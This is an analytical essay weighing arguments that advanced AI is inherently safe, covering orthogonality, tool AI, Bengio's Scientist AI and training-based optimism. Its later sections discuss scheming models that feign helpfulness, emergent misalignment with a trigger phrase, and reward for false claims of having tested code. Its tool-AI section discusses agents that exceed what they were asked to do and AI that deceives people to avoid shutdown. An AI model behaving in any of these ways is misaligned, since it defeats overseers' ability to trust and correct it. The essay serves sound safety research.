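Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, extended the defence to the AIs that people could build. He argued first that superintelligent agents with almost any goal are possible, and then that if humans can build an AI of human-level intelligence, they can build one with any goal. He argued that the same holds for any superintelligence humans could create, directly or indirectly.

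In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman considered three ways intelligence might lead to kindness. A machine might treat people well because doing so served its other goals, because it had a lasting benevolent disposition, or because it valued human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that these routes were either insufficient or unlikely to arise in highly intelligent systems unless somebody designed for them.

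### Possible minds and likely minds

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about possibility. It refutes the claim that a superintelligence is bound to be good, since one possible counterexample is enough, but it does not establish how likely a real superintelligence is to be bad. Bostrom himself notes that the thesis does not show how easy it would be in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

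People often move from the modest claim that AI will not necessarily be benign to a much bolder one. Sasha Cooper's *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022) distinguishes the modest claim from two others. The first, which Cooper finds plausible, is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, so caution is wise. The second, which Cooper finds much harder to defend, is that intelligence and motivation have almost no connection, so making AI share human aims is extremely unlikely to succeed. Cooper thinks that confusing the three claims has made hostile AI seem more probable than the arguments warrant.

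Some critics appear to refute the orthogonality thesis but argue only against the bolder claims. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic because the story assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The paper traces this assumption to classical decision theory, which represents what an agent knows and what it wants as independent variables. A convenient assumption in a formal theory is poor evidence about real minds. But an unrealistic mind may still be possible, and even if knowledge and values usually develop together, that doesn't tell us which values develop.

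An agent's surroundings may also lead it to give up its goal. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser that a stronger AI has captured. The captor offers to maintain a mountain of paperclips for ever if the maximiser will adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens otherwise to smash it and destroy every paperclip in reach. The maximiser gives up its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Häggström, James Miller and Yampolskiy use cases of this kind against the claim that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible with every environment. The cases don't refute the weaker claim that nearly every pairing is compatible with some environment. They also give little reason to think AI is safe, because the new goal comes from whoever has the most power, and that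 party need not be good.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom defines it, but still think the case for catastrophic risk fails. They reconstruct that case as two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They believe "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means *general* intelligence, which lets a machine escape human control because it outdoes people in virtually every field. In the second, it means *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. They argue that a generally intelligent machine would also be good at ethics, and could reflect on its goals and revise them, as humans do.

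Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary descendant of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Writers on AI risk assume it could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but they do not expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why its thinking should stop there. If it is too narrow to reflect on its goal, they argue, it should also be too narrow to think of anything outside the Go board, and then it is no threat to humanity.

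Häggström answers that being able to consider a thought is different from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, and would reject it. Likewise, the Go player could consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the answer may be no. If it means "causing suffering", the machine can agree that the killing would be bad and still not care. To show that it would care, Müller and Cannon need moral truths that can motivate it, so their argument again depends on the disputed premises.

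The machine may also reflect on its goal and keep it, for the reason Bostrom gave for goal preservation. Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, uses this point against Müller and Cannon in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*. The machine he describes may know what morality requires and be able to revise its goals, but in most situations it has no reason to revise them.

Two of Müller and Cannon's examples fit this reply better than their argument, because intelligence doesn't produce a new final goal in either one. They compare a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But the general never questions whether to win the war. They also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point is for both to enjoy the game. The adult already cared about the child's enjoyment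 before the game began.

Häggström's reply also has a weakness, which he admits. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched was never really a paperclip maximiser, because its true goal must have included switching to something better. This assumes that such a machine can have fixed final goals, which would be impossible if the Moral Realism Tall Order were true. Häggström also suggests that people change their goals partly because they don't clearly know what their final goals are. A machine that got its goals from training might be just as unclear about them, so reflection could change them, but neither side has shown in which direction.

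Häggström credits Armstrong with a picture that allows for positions between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. In it, a mind's goal is a point that moves as the mind reflects. The point can come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, and always ends at the one true morality if the Tall Order is right. There might also be a limited number of resting places, some good for people and some terrible, and where a mind ended up would depend on where it started. In that case, greater intelligence could help a mind reach good values, but developers would still have to choose its starting goal well.

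Müller and Cannon warn that a highly capable instrumental system could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. They also think existential risk is worth investigating because they may have made a mistake.

### Cooperation as the rational strategy

The AI researchers Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall have defended a version of the argument that does not require moral truths. They hold that cooperation is the rational strategy for any agent that expects to exist for a long time, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would cooperate out of self-interest.

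A simple repeated game shows when this is correct. Suppose a machine earns 3 in every round in which it cooperates with people. If it betrays them, it earns 5 in that round and, because they punish it, only 1 in each round afterwards. Let d be the chance that there will be another round. The machine's expected earnings are:

Cooperate for ever: 3 / (1 − d)

Betray now: 5 + d / (1 − d)

Cooperation is at least as good when d is 1/2 or more. A machine that expects to last has a d close to 1, so in this game a long life favours cooperation, as Waser and Hall maintain.

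Suppose instead that people are less able to punish betrayal, so the machine gets 4 in every round after it. Betrayal is then the better choice whatever the value of d, because 4 is greater than 3. As d approaches 1, the single gain of 5 hardly matters, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether the machine does better with people or without them. A long life therefore makes cooperation more attractive only while people remain useful or able to retaliate.

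Lincoln Cannon reports in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010) that Fox raised this problem in a talk. Bostrom concludes that a machine that cooperated because doing so helped it calculate digits of pi would turn on people as soon as it expected that destroying them would yield more digits, and that years of good behaviour would give no warning.

Defenders of the cooperation argument could reply that a superintelligence would have to deal with other superintelligences, which could punish it even if humans could not. That might well keep powerful machines honest with one another, but it would protect people only if the other machines had some reason to punish a machine for harming people.

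A related idea is that wisdom is just a high degree of intelligence. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) calls this the "intelligence-completeness thesis" and rejects it. The thesis is that a truly intelligent agent looks far ahead, considers everyone its actions affect and avoids irreversible losses, because doing so helps it achieve any goal. But an agent that reasons this way is avoiding irreversible losses to its own goal. A paperclip maximiser would be careful not to exhaust its iron and might study people closely to predict them, but neither habit would make it value their lives.

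### The Superwisdom Thesis

Max Abecassis makes the most sweeping recent claim in *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong that credits Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 as his collaborator. He argues that a system that rewrites itself must be able to evaluate, because it has to tell good changes from bad ones. He maintains that this ability cannot be limited to engineering, and that a mind able to see why a honeycomb is efficient will also recognise value in a face or a moral decision. It would see that the living world is a rare and complex arrangement, and would preserve it. He concludes that a self-improving system could not keep an arbitrary, destructive goal.

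Hexagonal cells do enclose a given area with less wall than squares, although the saving is about 7 per cent, not the 15 per cent that Abecassis gives. Any competent mind could work this out. But hexagons are better for the purpose of saving wall, and an efficient design can serve a bad purpose. One commenter on the post agreed that a superintelligence would recognise elegance but denied that it would therefore value elegant things for their own sake. The premise about self-improvement has a similar gap. A self-improving system does need a standard for judging changes to itself, but that standard could be whether the changes lead to more paperclips.

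Even if the thesis were true, it would offer people less than its title suggests. A companion piece, *A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"*, is directed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence would kill everyone. The piece predicts "selective preservation of human populations" and the end of human supremacy on the planet. People who hope to live under a human government would not consider that outcome safe.

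Abecassis considers attempts to control superintelligence the greatest existential risk, because they would give human shortcomings far more power. Yet the *Critique* also says the real danger is "artificial near-intelligence", meaning systems strong enough to do massive harm but without the wisdom to question their goals. If so, developers have strong reason to confine each new system until there is good evidence that it has become wise. *Superwisdom Must Emerge Before Superhuman AI* recommends speed instead, on the grounds that it shortens the dangerous stage. This would be sensible only if developers could be confident that the systems would become wise, which is the claim in dispute.

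### Are cleverer people kinder?

These arguments draw much of their appeal from human experience. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Most of the outstanding researchers left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population, although Werner Heisenberg was an exception. Perhaps their intelligence helped them see what was wrong with Nazism.

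This example is weaker evidence than it first appears. Many of those scientists were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and the regime dismissed and threatened them, so they did not need unusual moral insight to oppose it. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, were committed Nazis. At most, the example suggests that more intelligent people tend to have better values, and a tendency with such exceptions does not guarantee that a single very powerful machine would have good values.

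Yampolskiy records a broader version of this argument. People became less violent and more inclusive as societies advanced, and some writers expect superintelligent machines to continue the trend. But human brains hardly changed over the centuries in which slavery went from normal to illegal, so laws, wealth, education and political struggle explain the change better than an increase in raw intelligence does. The history does suggest that knowledge and debate can improve people's values, and Aaronson has argued that anyone who accepts a practical version of the orthogonality thesis can no longer regard education as a means of moral improvement.

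One reply to Aaronson accepts that education has value. Learning changes what people do partly by showing them how their actions affect things they already care about. Someone who learns that an animal feels pain may stop hurting it because she already disliked causing pain. The same fact would not change the behaviour of an agent without that dislike, however well it understood the biology.

This is why human cases transfer poorly to machines. Bostrom remarks that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, yet their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. If clever people are kinder on average, that tells us what intelligence does in a brain that already has human feelings. AI systems that learn from human writing may be closer to us than Bostrom's sand-counter. *Architectural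 Wisdom* accepts that they may pick up patterns of reasoning that look wise, but warns that these patterns are not guaranteed to hold in situations unlike those in training. Any decency they acquired this way would come from what they learned from people, and a more intelligent system that had learned from something else might have none.

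## The argument that AI remains a tool

The arguments that machines lack drives or would learn good values are both about what machines would want. Other people think that question need not arise, because an AI system answers questions or makes predictions and a person decides what to do with the output. They argue that such a system, known as tool AI, has no plans of its own and takes no actions, so there is nothing to confine. If they are right, two of the conditions for serious harm are missing, because the system has no harmful aim and can affect the world only through people.

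Some people predict that advanced AI will consist of tools, while others advise developers to build tools. Only the prediction could support the claim that AI is inherently safe, because advising developers to build one kind of system implies that another kind is possible and worse.

### Karnofsky's map program

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known version of this argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), while he was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was assessing the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, which hoped to work out what goals would make a superintelligent agent safe. Karnofsky objected that the institute had neglected a safer kind of machine, and gave Google Maps as an example. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings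 and look at another. Google Maps plans routes far better than Karnofsky does, but it gains nothing by tricking him into taking one.

Karnofsky reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to a single step. Both begin with the same calculation:

a* = the action with the highest predicted score, given the data

Tool: explain a* to the user

Agent: carry out a*

If programmers can separate the step that calculates the best action from the step that follows, they can have the software either report the result or act on it. Karnofsky suspected, without great confidence, that intelligence always involves weighing up actions before taking one, so this separation would usually be possible. Since practically all existing software could run as a tool, he thought people should expect the same of AGI. He also distinguished a tool from a confined agent, because a tool does not try to escape and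 so would not try to persuade its gatekeeper to release it.

Critics told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather information, which is a way of acting. He answered that a tool could work from a fixed set of data, perhaps with a few safe ways of collecting more, and recommend any further collection to its users. Others expected people to build agents anyway in a race for power. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would ignore theories of safe goals too. He thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, which implies that some AI does need to be contained.

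He did not think every AI design was safe. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome from a superintelligent agent above 90 per cent, even if a hundred outstanding experts had checked its goals. He thought tools were dangerous too, though much less so.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, applied a similar idea to the whole of AI development. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that general intelligence could consist of many services, each with a limited task, rather than a single agent. Some of these services would develop new ones, so AI could speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself.

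Translation is Drexler's main example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. A better translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task would still be to turn one text into another and stop. Drexler supported his case with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If so, a superintelligent system can have a small goal that ends in a few seconds, which gives it little reason to seek resources or protect itself.

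Separate services would also allow checks that a single agent would not. One system could produce a design and others could check it for faults, while developers tested each component on its own. Drexler thought these components need not conspire, because a fixed function that turns inputs into outputs cannot negotiate with another.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks events have supported this view. In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) credits Drexler with predicting, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of improving services rather than as one inscrutable, independent agent.

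Drexler's model also includes agents with limited tasks, and he saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He expected advanced services to make a dangerous general agent easier to build, and he thought somebody would build one unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to. He also warned that services could help people who meant harm, and that several services working together might behave like an agent nobody had designed.

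### Harmful plans without a harmful planner

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), who answered Karnofsky for the Singularity Institute, argued that a plan can be dangerous even if the system that produced it never acts. He wrote that a map program is a misleading example because its users can understand its answer, as when a driver sees that a bridge is closed. If a far more capable system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, its users may be unable to check how the protein will fold and have to trust the answer.

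A planner cannot examine every possible answer to a hard question. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how hard planning can be even when the rules are simple. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that improved on human work would have to invent its own methods. Its answer would then depend on which solutions were easy to find with those methods, as well as on what the user wanted.

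An obvious remedy is to require answers that people can understand, but then the system has to predict how people will react to them. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system reports that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself in despair, so the report comes true and the disease is gone at no expense. A system that scores its reports for accuracy would rate this one highly. If it instead scores what happens after the patient reads the report, a useful falsehood may score higher than the truth.

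Drexler's proposal for advisory systems answers part of this objection. Developers could have the system score a plan by what would happen if the client carried it out, excluding the effect of the message itself. Frightening or flattering the client would then not raise the score. The client could still follow a plan with a hidden flaw. Testing would catch some flaws, since researchers can try a new protein on cells before giving it to patients. Testing helps much less when people can carry out a plan only once, or when its damage appears years later.

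Yudkowsky objected that "make suggestions but don't act" is an English phrase, and somebody still has to write a program that does what it describes. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain, and he allowed that a system that only plans might turn out to be the best design. His objection is a good reason not to call tools inherently safe, but they could still be safer than agents, because a bad suggestion does nothing until a person follows it, and that person may notice the mistake.

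### Why owners turn tools into agents

Having a person review or carry out an AI's suggestions costs money and takes time. In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would therefore outcompete tools. A trading program that waits for approval loses to one that trades at once. Agents can also learn faster, because they can choose what to try and see what happens. A programming assistant that runs its own code and reads the error messages will find mistakes that it would miss if it could only suggest code.

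Yudkowsky had already challenged Karnofsky's claim that software naturally makes suggestions. Computers move data around in memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without the user's approval. People notice the software that requires their approval and overlook the much larger amount that acts without it.

A simple calculation shows when an owner will stop checking. Let e be the chance that a suggestion is wrong, k the share of errors that a human reviewer catches, L the owner's loss from each error and c the cost of a review. Reviewing pays the owner if:

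k × e × L > c

Suppose that reviewing an AI's suggestion costs $1 and catches half the errors, and that each error costs the owner $100. Reviewing then saves the owner money only if more than one suggestion in 50 is wrong. If each error also costs other people $400, reviewing lowers total costs whenever more than one suggestion in 250 is wrong. Between those two rates, the owner saves money by dropping the reviewer, and other people bear most of the losses. So better AI leads to less checking, and owners may stop checking too early.

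Drexler doubted that competition would push people to hand over their most important decisions. He accepted that speed matters in markets and on battlefields, and that people might let AI make tactical decisions there despite the risks. But he argued that strategic decisions leave more time to think, and that the stakes give people a strong reason to stay in charge. This is plausible when a decision is plainly strategic, but less reassuring when many small choices add up to a large one. For example, a company might let software set thousands of prices and only later find out what its pricing policy has become.

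The market argument gives owners a reason to let AI act, but not necessarily a reason to give it an open-ended goal. An agent that books a flight and then stops is still a service in Drexler's sense. The argument counts against the prediction that AI will only answer questions, but it doesn't settle how long agents will run or how much freedom they will have.

### How a loop turns a predictor into an agent

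Very little has to be added to a tool to make it an agent. Suppose a choir secretary wants to schedule a rehearsal next week for a time when as many singers as possible can come. A language model on its own can only produce text, so the secretary uses a short program that sends the model a description of the task and a list of commands it can use: read the singers' calendars, list the free rooms, book a room and send an e-mail.

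The model outputs the command to read the calendars. The program recognises the command, runs it, adds the results to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The calendars show that 28 of the 30 singers are free on Thursday, so the model outputs a command to list Thursday's free rooms. There are none. The program adds that result to the text, and the model outputs a command to check Tuesday, when 22 singers are free. A hall is available, so the model outputs commands to book it and e-mail the choir, and the program runs both. The model then outputs a message that the task is complete, and the program stops.

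At each step the model only turned one text into another, as a tool does. But the model and the program together were an agent, because they pursued a goal, changed course when Thursday did not work out, and produced a booking and 30 e-mails. Nobody had retrained the model or given it a desire for rehearsals. In Karnofsky's terms, the program replaced "explain" with "carry out" and then repeated the calculation with new data.

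Now suppose the booking system also lets users cancel other people's reservations, and cancelling the chess club's Thursday booking would allow six more singers to come. If the model only suggested this, the secretary would probably refuse. In the loop, the program will cancel the booking if the model produces the cancel command, unless someone has removed that command or set the program to ask first.

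Bengio's *AI Scientists* makes the same point in general terms. A network that answers questions can direct actions if each question contains a goal and up-to-date measurements of the world. Karnofsky's own answer about data collection also leads in this direction, because he suggested that developers could give a tool more autonomy over time by dropping human review of particular steps once they had proved reliable. Each change might be sensible, but a developer who kept making them would end up with an agent.

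### The tool argument in 2026

By 2026 it was ordinary practice to use AI systems as agents. The issue of Clark's newsletter that praised Drexler was headlined "My agents are working. Are yours?" Nvidia's safety platform for agents would have little purpose if AI only answered questions, and AI systems carried out the attack on Hugging Face rather than advising on it.

The tool argument is out of date as a description of AI in general. Karnofsky was right that programmers can usually run a system as a tool, and many people still use AI only to answer questions, but he was wrong to predict from this what people would do once systems became capable enough to act. "AI is a tool" now describes one way of running a model, and its owner can choose to run it another way.

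Drexler's prediction has held up better, because people use AI largely as a set of services. But he expected general ability to come from many specialised components working together, and large language models combine much of it in one system. The same model can translate a letter, write a program and plan a journey. This makes it easier to build a general agent, because a single model can choose the steps, write the commands and interpret the results.

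The idea remains useful as a design proposal. A developer can withhold commands that would let a system change anything outside itself, or require a person to approve each one. Both measures are forms of containment because they limit what the system can affect. If Karnofsky is right that a tool has no wish to escape, they should be easy to maintain, since the system would not work against them. But they depend on whoever controls the surrounding program. If a developer publishes the model, anyone able to run it can write a loop that carries out its commands without approval.

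### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a non-agentic "Scientist AI" is the leading current form of the tool idea, and it is stricter than Karnofsky's. In an early account, Bengio models the system on an idealised scientist who reads everything, including reports of other people's experiments, but never runs any. The system produces theories that might explain the data, but it has no goals and makes no plans.

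Many theories can fit the same data, so the system gives each one a probability, with more weight on simple theories that explain the data well. Bengio proposes a separate network to answer questions. To estimate whether an action would do harm, it would average over the theories:

P(harm | action, data) = sum over all theories of P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose one theory, with a probability of 90 per cent, gives a new drug a 0.01 per cent chance of causing serious harm. A rival theory, with a probability of 10 per cent, puts the chance at 20 per cent. The weighted average is about 2 per cent. If people have set the limit at 1 per cent, a system that uses this average rejects the drug. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would approve it. Bengio thinks current training methods may produce systems that make this mistake, because a system can settle on one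 of the many theories that fit its data.

The system could therefore also check the actions of agents and block those that seem too risky. Bengio describes this as a quantitative guarantee, but the guarantee is only as accurate as the probabilities behind it. Calculating those probabilities exactly is not feasible, so he relies on large neural networks to approximate them. He expects the networks to approach the right answers as they grow and train for longer, but this gives users no measure of how far off a particular network is today. If the same danger is missing from every theory with much weight, averaging across the theories will miss it too.

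Bengio recognises that the question-answering network could direct an agent. He regards the network that only produces theories as the safest part of the design. But even theories can help someone who means harm. A good account of how a virus spreads, for example, is useful to an attacker as well as a doctor.

Bengio proposes Scientist AI because he thinks agents are dangerous. He fears that a system able to plan might adopt self-preservation as a subgoal, deceive people to avoid being turned off, or serve a malicious owner. His proposal is therefore a case for safety by design, and it assumes that AI is not inherently safe. He also warns that people could still build agents for profit or military advantage, however good the alternative. He suggests banning powerful autonomous systems unless their developers can prove them safe, but wonders whether the present world order can coordinate well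 enough to do this.

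## The argument that training makes AI safe by default

Bengio wants AI systems without goals because he fears the goals that training might give an agent. Other researchers think developers already control those goals well. They expect AI systems to be capable agents with roughly the goals their developers train them to have. If they are right, an AI system could have a harmful goal but would be unlikely to acquire one by accident.

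"Safe by default" can mean two things. It may mean that any training that makes a system capable also makes it safe, without special effort. Or it may mean that companies usually end up with safe systems because they test each model and change the training when it fails. Air travel is safe because of similar work, even though aeroplanes are not inherently safe. Evidence that this work succeeds is good news, but it doesn't show that AI would be safe without it.

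### What developers can control

The machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the best-known case for optimism in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 per cent.

Their argument depends on how developers make a language model. The model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it turns one text into another. They start as random values. A training program gives the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and calculates how a small change to each parameter would have affected the error. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly and repeats this with more text. Engineers call this stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Afterwards, developers train the model on examples of good answers and reward it for responses that people prefer.

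Belrose and Pope, like LeCun, point out that developers have more direct control over a machine than anyone has over a person. A developer can read every parameter, copy the model, run the same conversation a thousand times with small variations, and change any part of the network. Belrose and Pope also argue that SGD would tend to remove a secret plot, because the parts of the network used for plotting would take up capacity that training could use to improve the model's performance.

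Belrose and Pope also expect models to learn human values early. Human writing is full of judgments about what is fair, cruel or helpful, and a model has to learn many of them to predict text well. It should therefore grasp them before it is capable enough to be dangerous. They compare this with the human brain, where fairly crude internal rewards reliably produce traits such as empathy for one's family. They argue that developers can set a model's rewards much more precisely than evolution set the brain's.

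*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that having a model's parameters is far from understanding them, and that research into what they mean is slow. This is a good reason to doubt that developers could find a hidden aim by inspecting the parameters. It weakens the point about SGD less, because SGD adjusts the parameters whether or not anyone understands them.

But SGD corrects only what affects the training score. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that a person can keep a secret desire for years, and that thinking about other things does not erase it. A model might likewise keep an unwanted aim that made no difference in training. Belrose and Pope's argument about capacity gives some reason to expect such an aim to fade, but no estimate of how quickly or completely.

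Rewards have a similar limit, since people can reward only what they notice. Suppose a model writes that it tested a program when it didn't. If the person rating the answer doesn't check, they reward the false claim, and training makes similar claims more likely. Learning human concepts doesn't prevent this, because a model can learn what honesty is and still be rewarded for dishonest answers.

Writers also disagree about how much human text helps. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, rejects their claim that today's training methods will produce alien preferences, because the two support it with an analogy to evolution instead of a testable theory. Belrose does not want the case for optimism to depend on human text. In a comment under Byrnes's post, she said her arguments do not require future AI to resemble a language model and should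 hold as long as developers adjust the network directly.

Byrnes also objects in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that even an easy technical solution would leave reasons to fear a takeover, because competitors might not coordinate on using it. This objection applies even if Belrose and Pope are entirely right about training.

### The counting argument for scheming

A model might cooperate in training only because doing so will leave it freer to pursue some other aim later. Researchers call such a model a schemer. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent, assuming that developers use ordinary methods to train a goal-directed model sophisticated enough to scheme.

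One of his arguments counts the goals a model might have. A model that is not scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as actually wanting to do the task. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as filling the world with paperclips or with poetry, because pretending to be helpful will get it through training. Many more possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn high scores. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

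In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that training nearly always produces networks that are useless outside their training data. There are many more ways for a network to memorise its training examples than to learn the general rule behind them, because a network that has only memorised can give any answers at all to new questions, while one that has learned the rule has to give the right ones.

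They illustrate this with a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair is:

19,999^100,000,000

This number has more than 430 million digits. The researchers trained the network on only 992 examples, which don't determine the answers for the other 99,999,008 pairs. Almost every way of filling in those answers is wrong for nearly all of these pairs, but the network still learned to add pairs it hadn't seen.

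Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad solutions but SGD avoids them. The team deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. They found such networks close to the one that ordinary training had reached, which scored 98.5 per cent on new examples in a task where guessing would score 50.

Belrose and Pope think the mistake is to give every possibility the same probability when nobody knows which is likelier. This rule, the principle of indifference, gives different answers depending on how people divide up the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about a die could give each face one chance in six, or could divide the outcomes into "six" and "not six" and give each one chance in two. One in six is right for ordinary dice because manufacturers make them symmetrical, but nobody has made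 SGD treat all networks alike.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this reasoning to a creationist argument. Creationists calculate that almost no random chain of amino acids would form a working protein, and conclude that proteins cannot have evolved. The calculation is irrelevant because natural selection does not pick chains at random, and training does not pick networks at random either. The comparison defeats the argument from numbers, but it does not show that the trained network will be safe. Selection keeps what helps an organism reproduce, and training keeps what earns a high score, which may differ from what the developers wanted.

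Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model has a goal stored in one place. They think it learns many habits suited to different situations, and that people describe the overall pattern as a goal. Their example is a hospital program that generates plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained filter rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Even if the program searched an enormous number of plans, they expect it would exploit quirks in the filter, perhaps by telling staff to clean the room forever and never operate, rather than blackmail the hospital into giving up surgery. The example makes sophisticated scheming seem less likely, but the program would still fail to get the operation done.

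Some people who worry about AI accept much of this criticism. Alexander Turner wrote a memo criticizing the use of counting arguments to predict deceptive models, though his own theorem about power-seeking also counts possible goals. He was concerned that campaigners were basing policy proposals in Washington on unsound reasoning.

### Counting with weights

The best replies still count possibilities but don't assume that all of them are equally likely. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Byrnes argues that a sensible count gives more weight to simple solutions. A count weighted this way predicts that networks will learn to add, because addition is simpler than a random table of answers. The prediction about schemers may also hold under this weighting.

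A toy calculation shows how. Suppose that a long string of zeros and ones determines how a network behaves. Each digit that must have a particular value halves the number of strings that qualify. Let honest helpfulness fix h digits and scheming fix s digits, with the schemer's exact goal left open. Then:

schemers ÷ honest models = 2^(h − s)

If h is 30, there are 1,024 schemers for every honest model when s is 20, but 1,024 honest models for every schemer when s is 40. The ratio depends on how much has to be in place before a network can scheme, and nobody has measured that for a real network.

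Byrnes accepts that planning and deception are complicated abilities, which most networks lack. But he thinks anyone asking about very powerful AI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive, so needing these abilities doesn't make scheming any more complex. He also accepts that a schemer has to do extra work to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. Training that favours quick computation would therefore disfavour schemers, though perhaps only slightly.

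Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks will scheme because they think networks are better at many short chains of reasoning than at one long one, and tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually as their inputs change. A schemer would have to switch from helpful to hostile behaviour when it noticed a subtle sign that it could get away with it. These tendencies are reasonable grounds for doubt, but training can overcome them.

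Memorising is also easier to detect than scheming, which weakens the comparison. Researchers can expose a network that has memorised its examples by testing it on new ones. A scheming model would pass those tests too if it recognised them as tests or saw no advantage in failing. Success on new examples therefore shows that the model has learned the task, but it is much weaker evidence about why the model does the task well.

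Carlsmith relies more on what he calls a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways a model could scheme and still earn high rewards, so he gives scheming substantial weight unless there is a reason to think training would avoid them. He admits that this is not especially principled. Belrose and Pope answer that a hazy argument for memorisation would have sounded just as plausible but been wrong. Carlsmith welcomed the challenge, and he puts more hope in experiments than in theory.

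A video-game experiment gives some support to both sides. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the right and ignored it. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels largely fixed the problem. The agent, which was far too simple to scheme, did not learn the intended goal by default, but a small correction taught it something close to that goal once somebody had noticed the ambiguity.

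Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their criticism does not justify so small a number, because refuting an argument for scheming does not show that scheming is unlikely. According to *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, counting arguments hold only when there is no good reason to expect the rarer outcome. Training may well provide such a reason, and experiments are the way to find out whether it does.

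### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already had safety training. They used 6,000 programming tasks, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The examples contained nothing about politics, ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming.

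On a selected set of questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. Some of these answers expressed a wish for AI to dominate humans, and others gave harmful advice. The original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The effect also appeared in other models, but it was strongest in GPT-4o and one version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models.

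Models trained on secure code stayed well behaved. Models trained on the same insecure code also stayed well behaved in a version where the user asked for it for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. One explanation is that the model had learned from human text what sort of character secretly gives people dangerous code, and the training made it behave more like that character in general.

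If that is right, the result complicates Belrose and Pope's point about human text. A model that learns human values from text also learns what violating them looks like, and a small amount of training can shift its behaviour in either direction. The experiment is evidence that safety training does not leave good behaviour firmly in place. Because the researchers chose harmful examples and most answers were still acceptable, it is not evidence that ordinary training makes models malicious.

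In another part of the study, the team trained a model on examples in which only requests containing a particular phrase received insecure answers. The trained model seemed normal unless a question contained the phrase. Networks can therefore learn to switch behaviour on a cue, despite the preference for gradual change that Belrose and Pope describe. But this model was shown examples of the switch during training, whereas a schemer would have to develop the behaviour without them.

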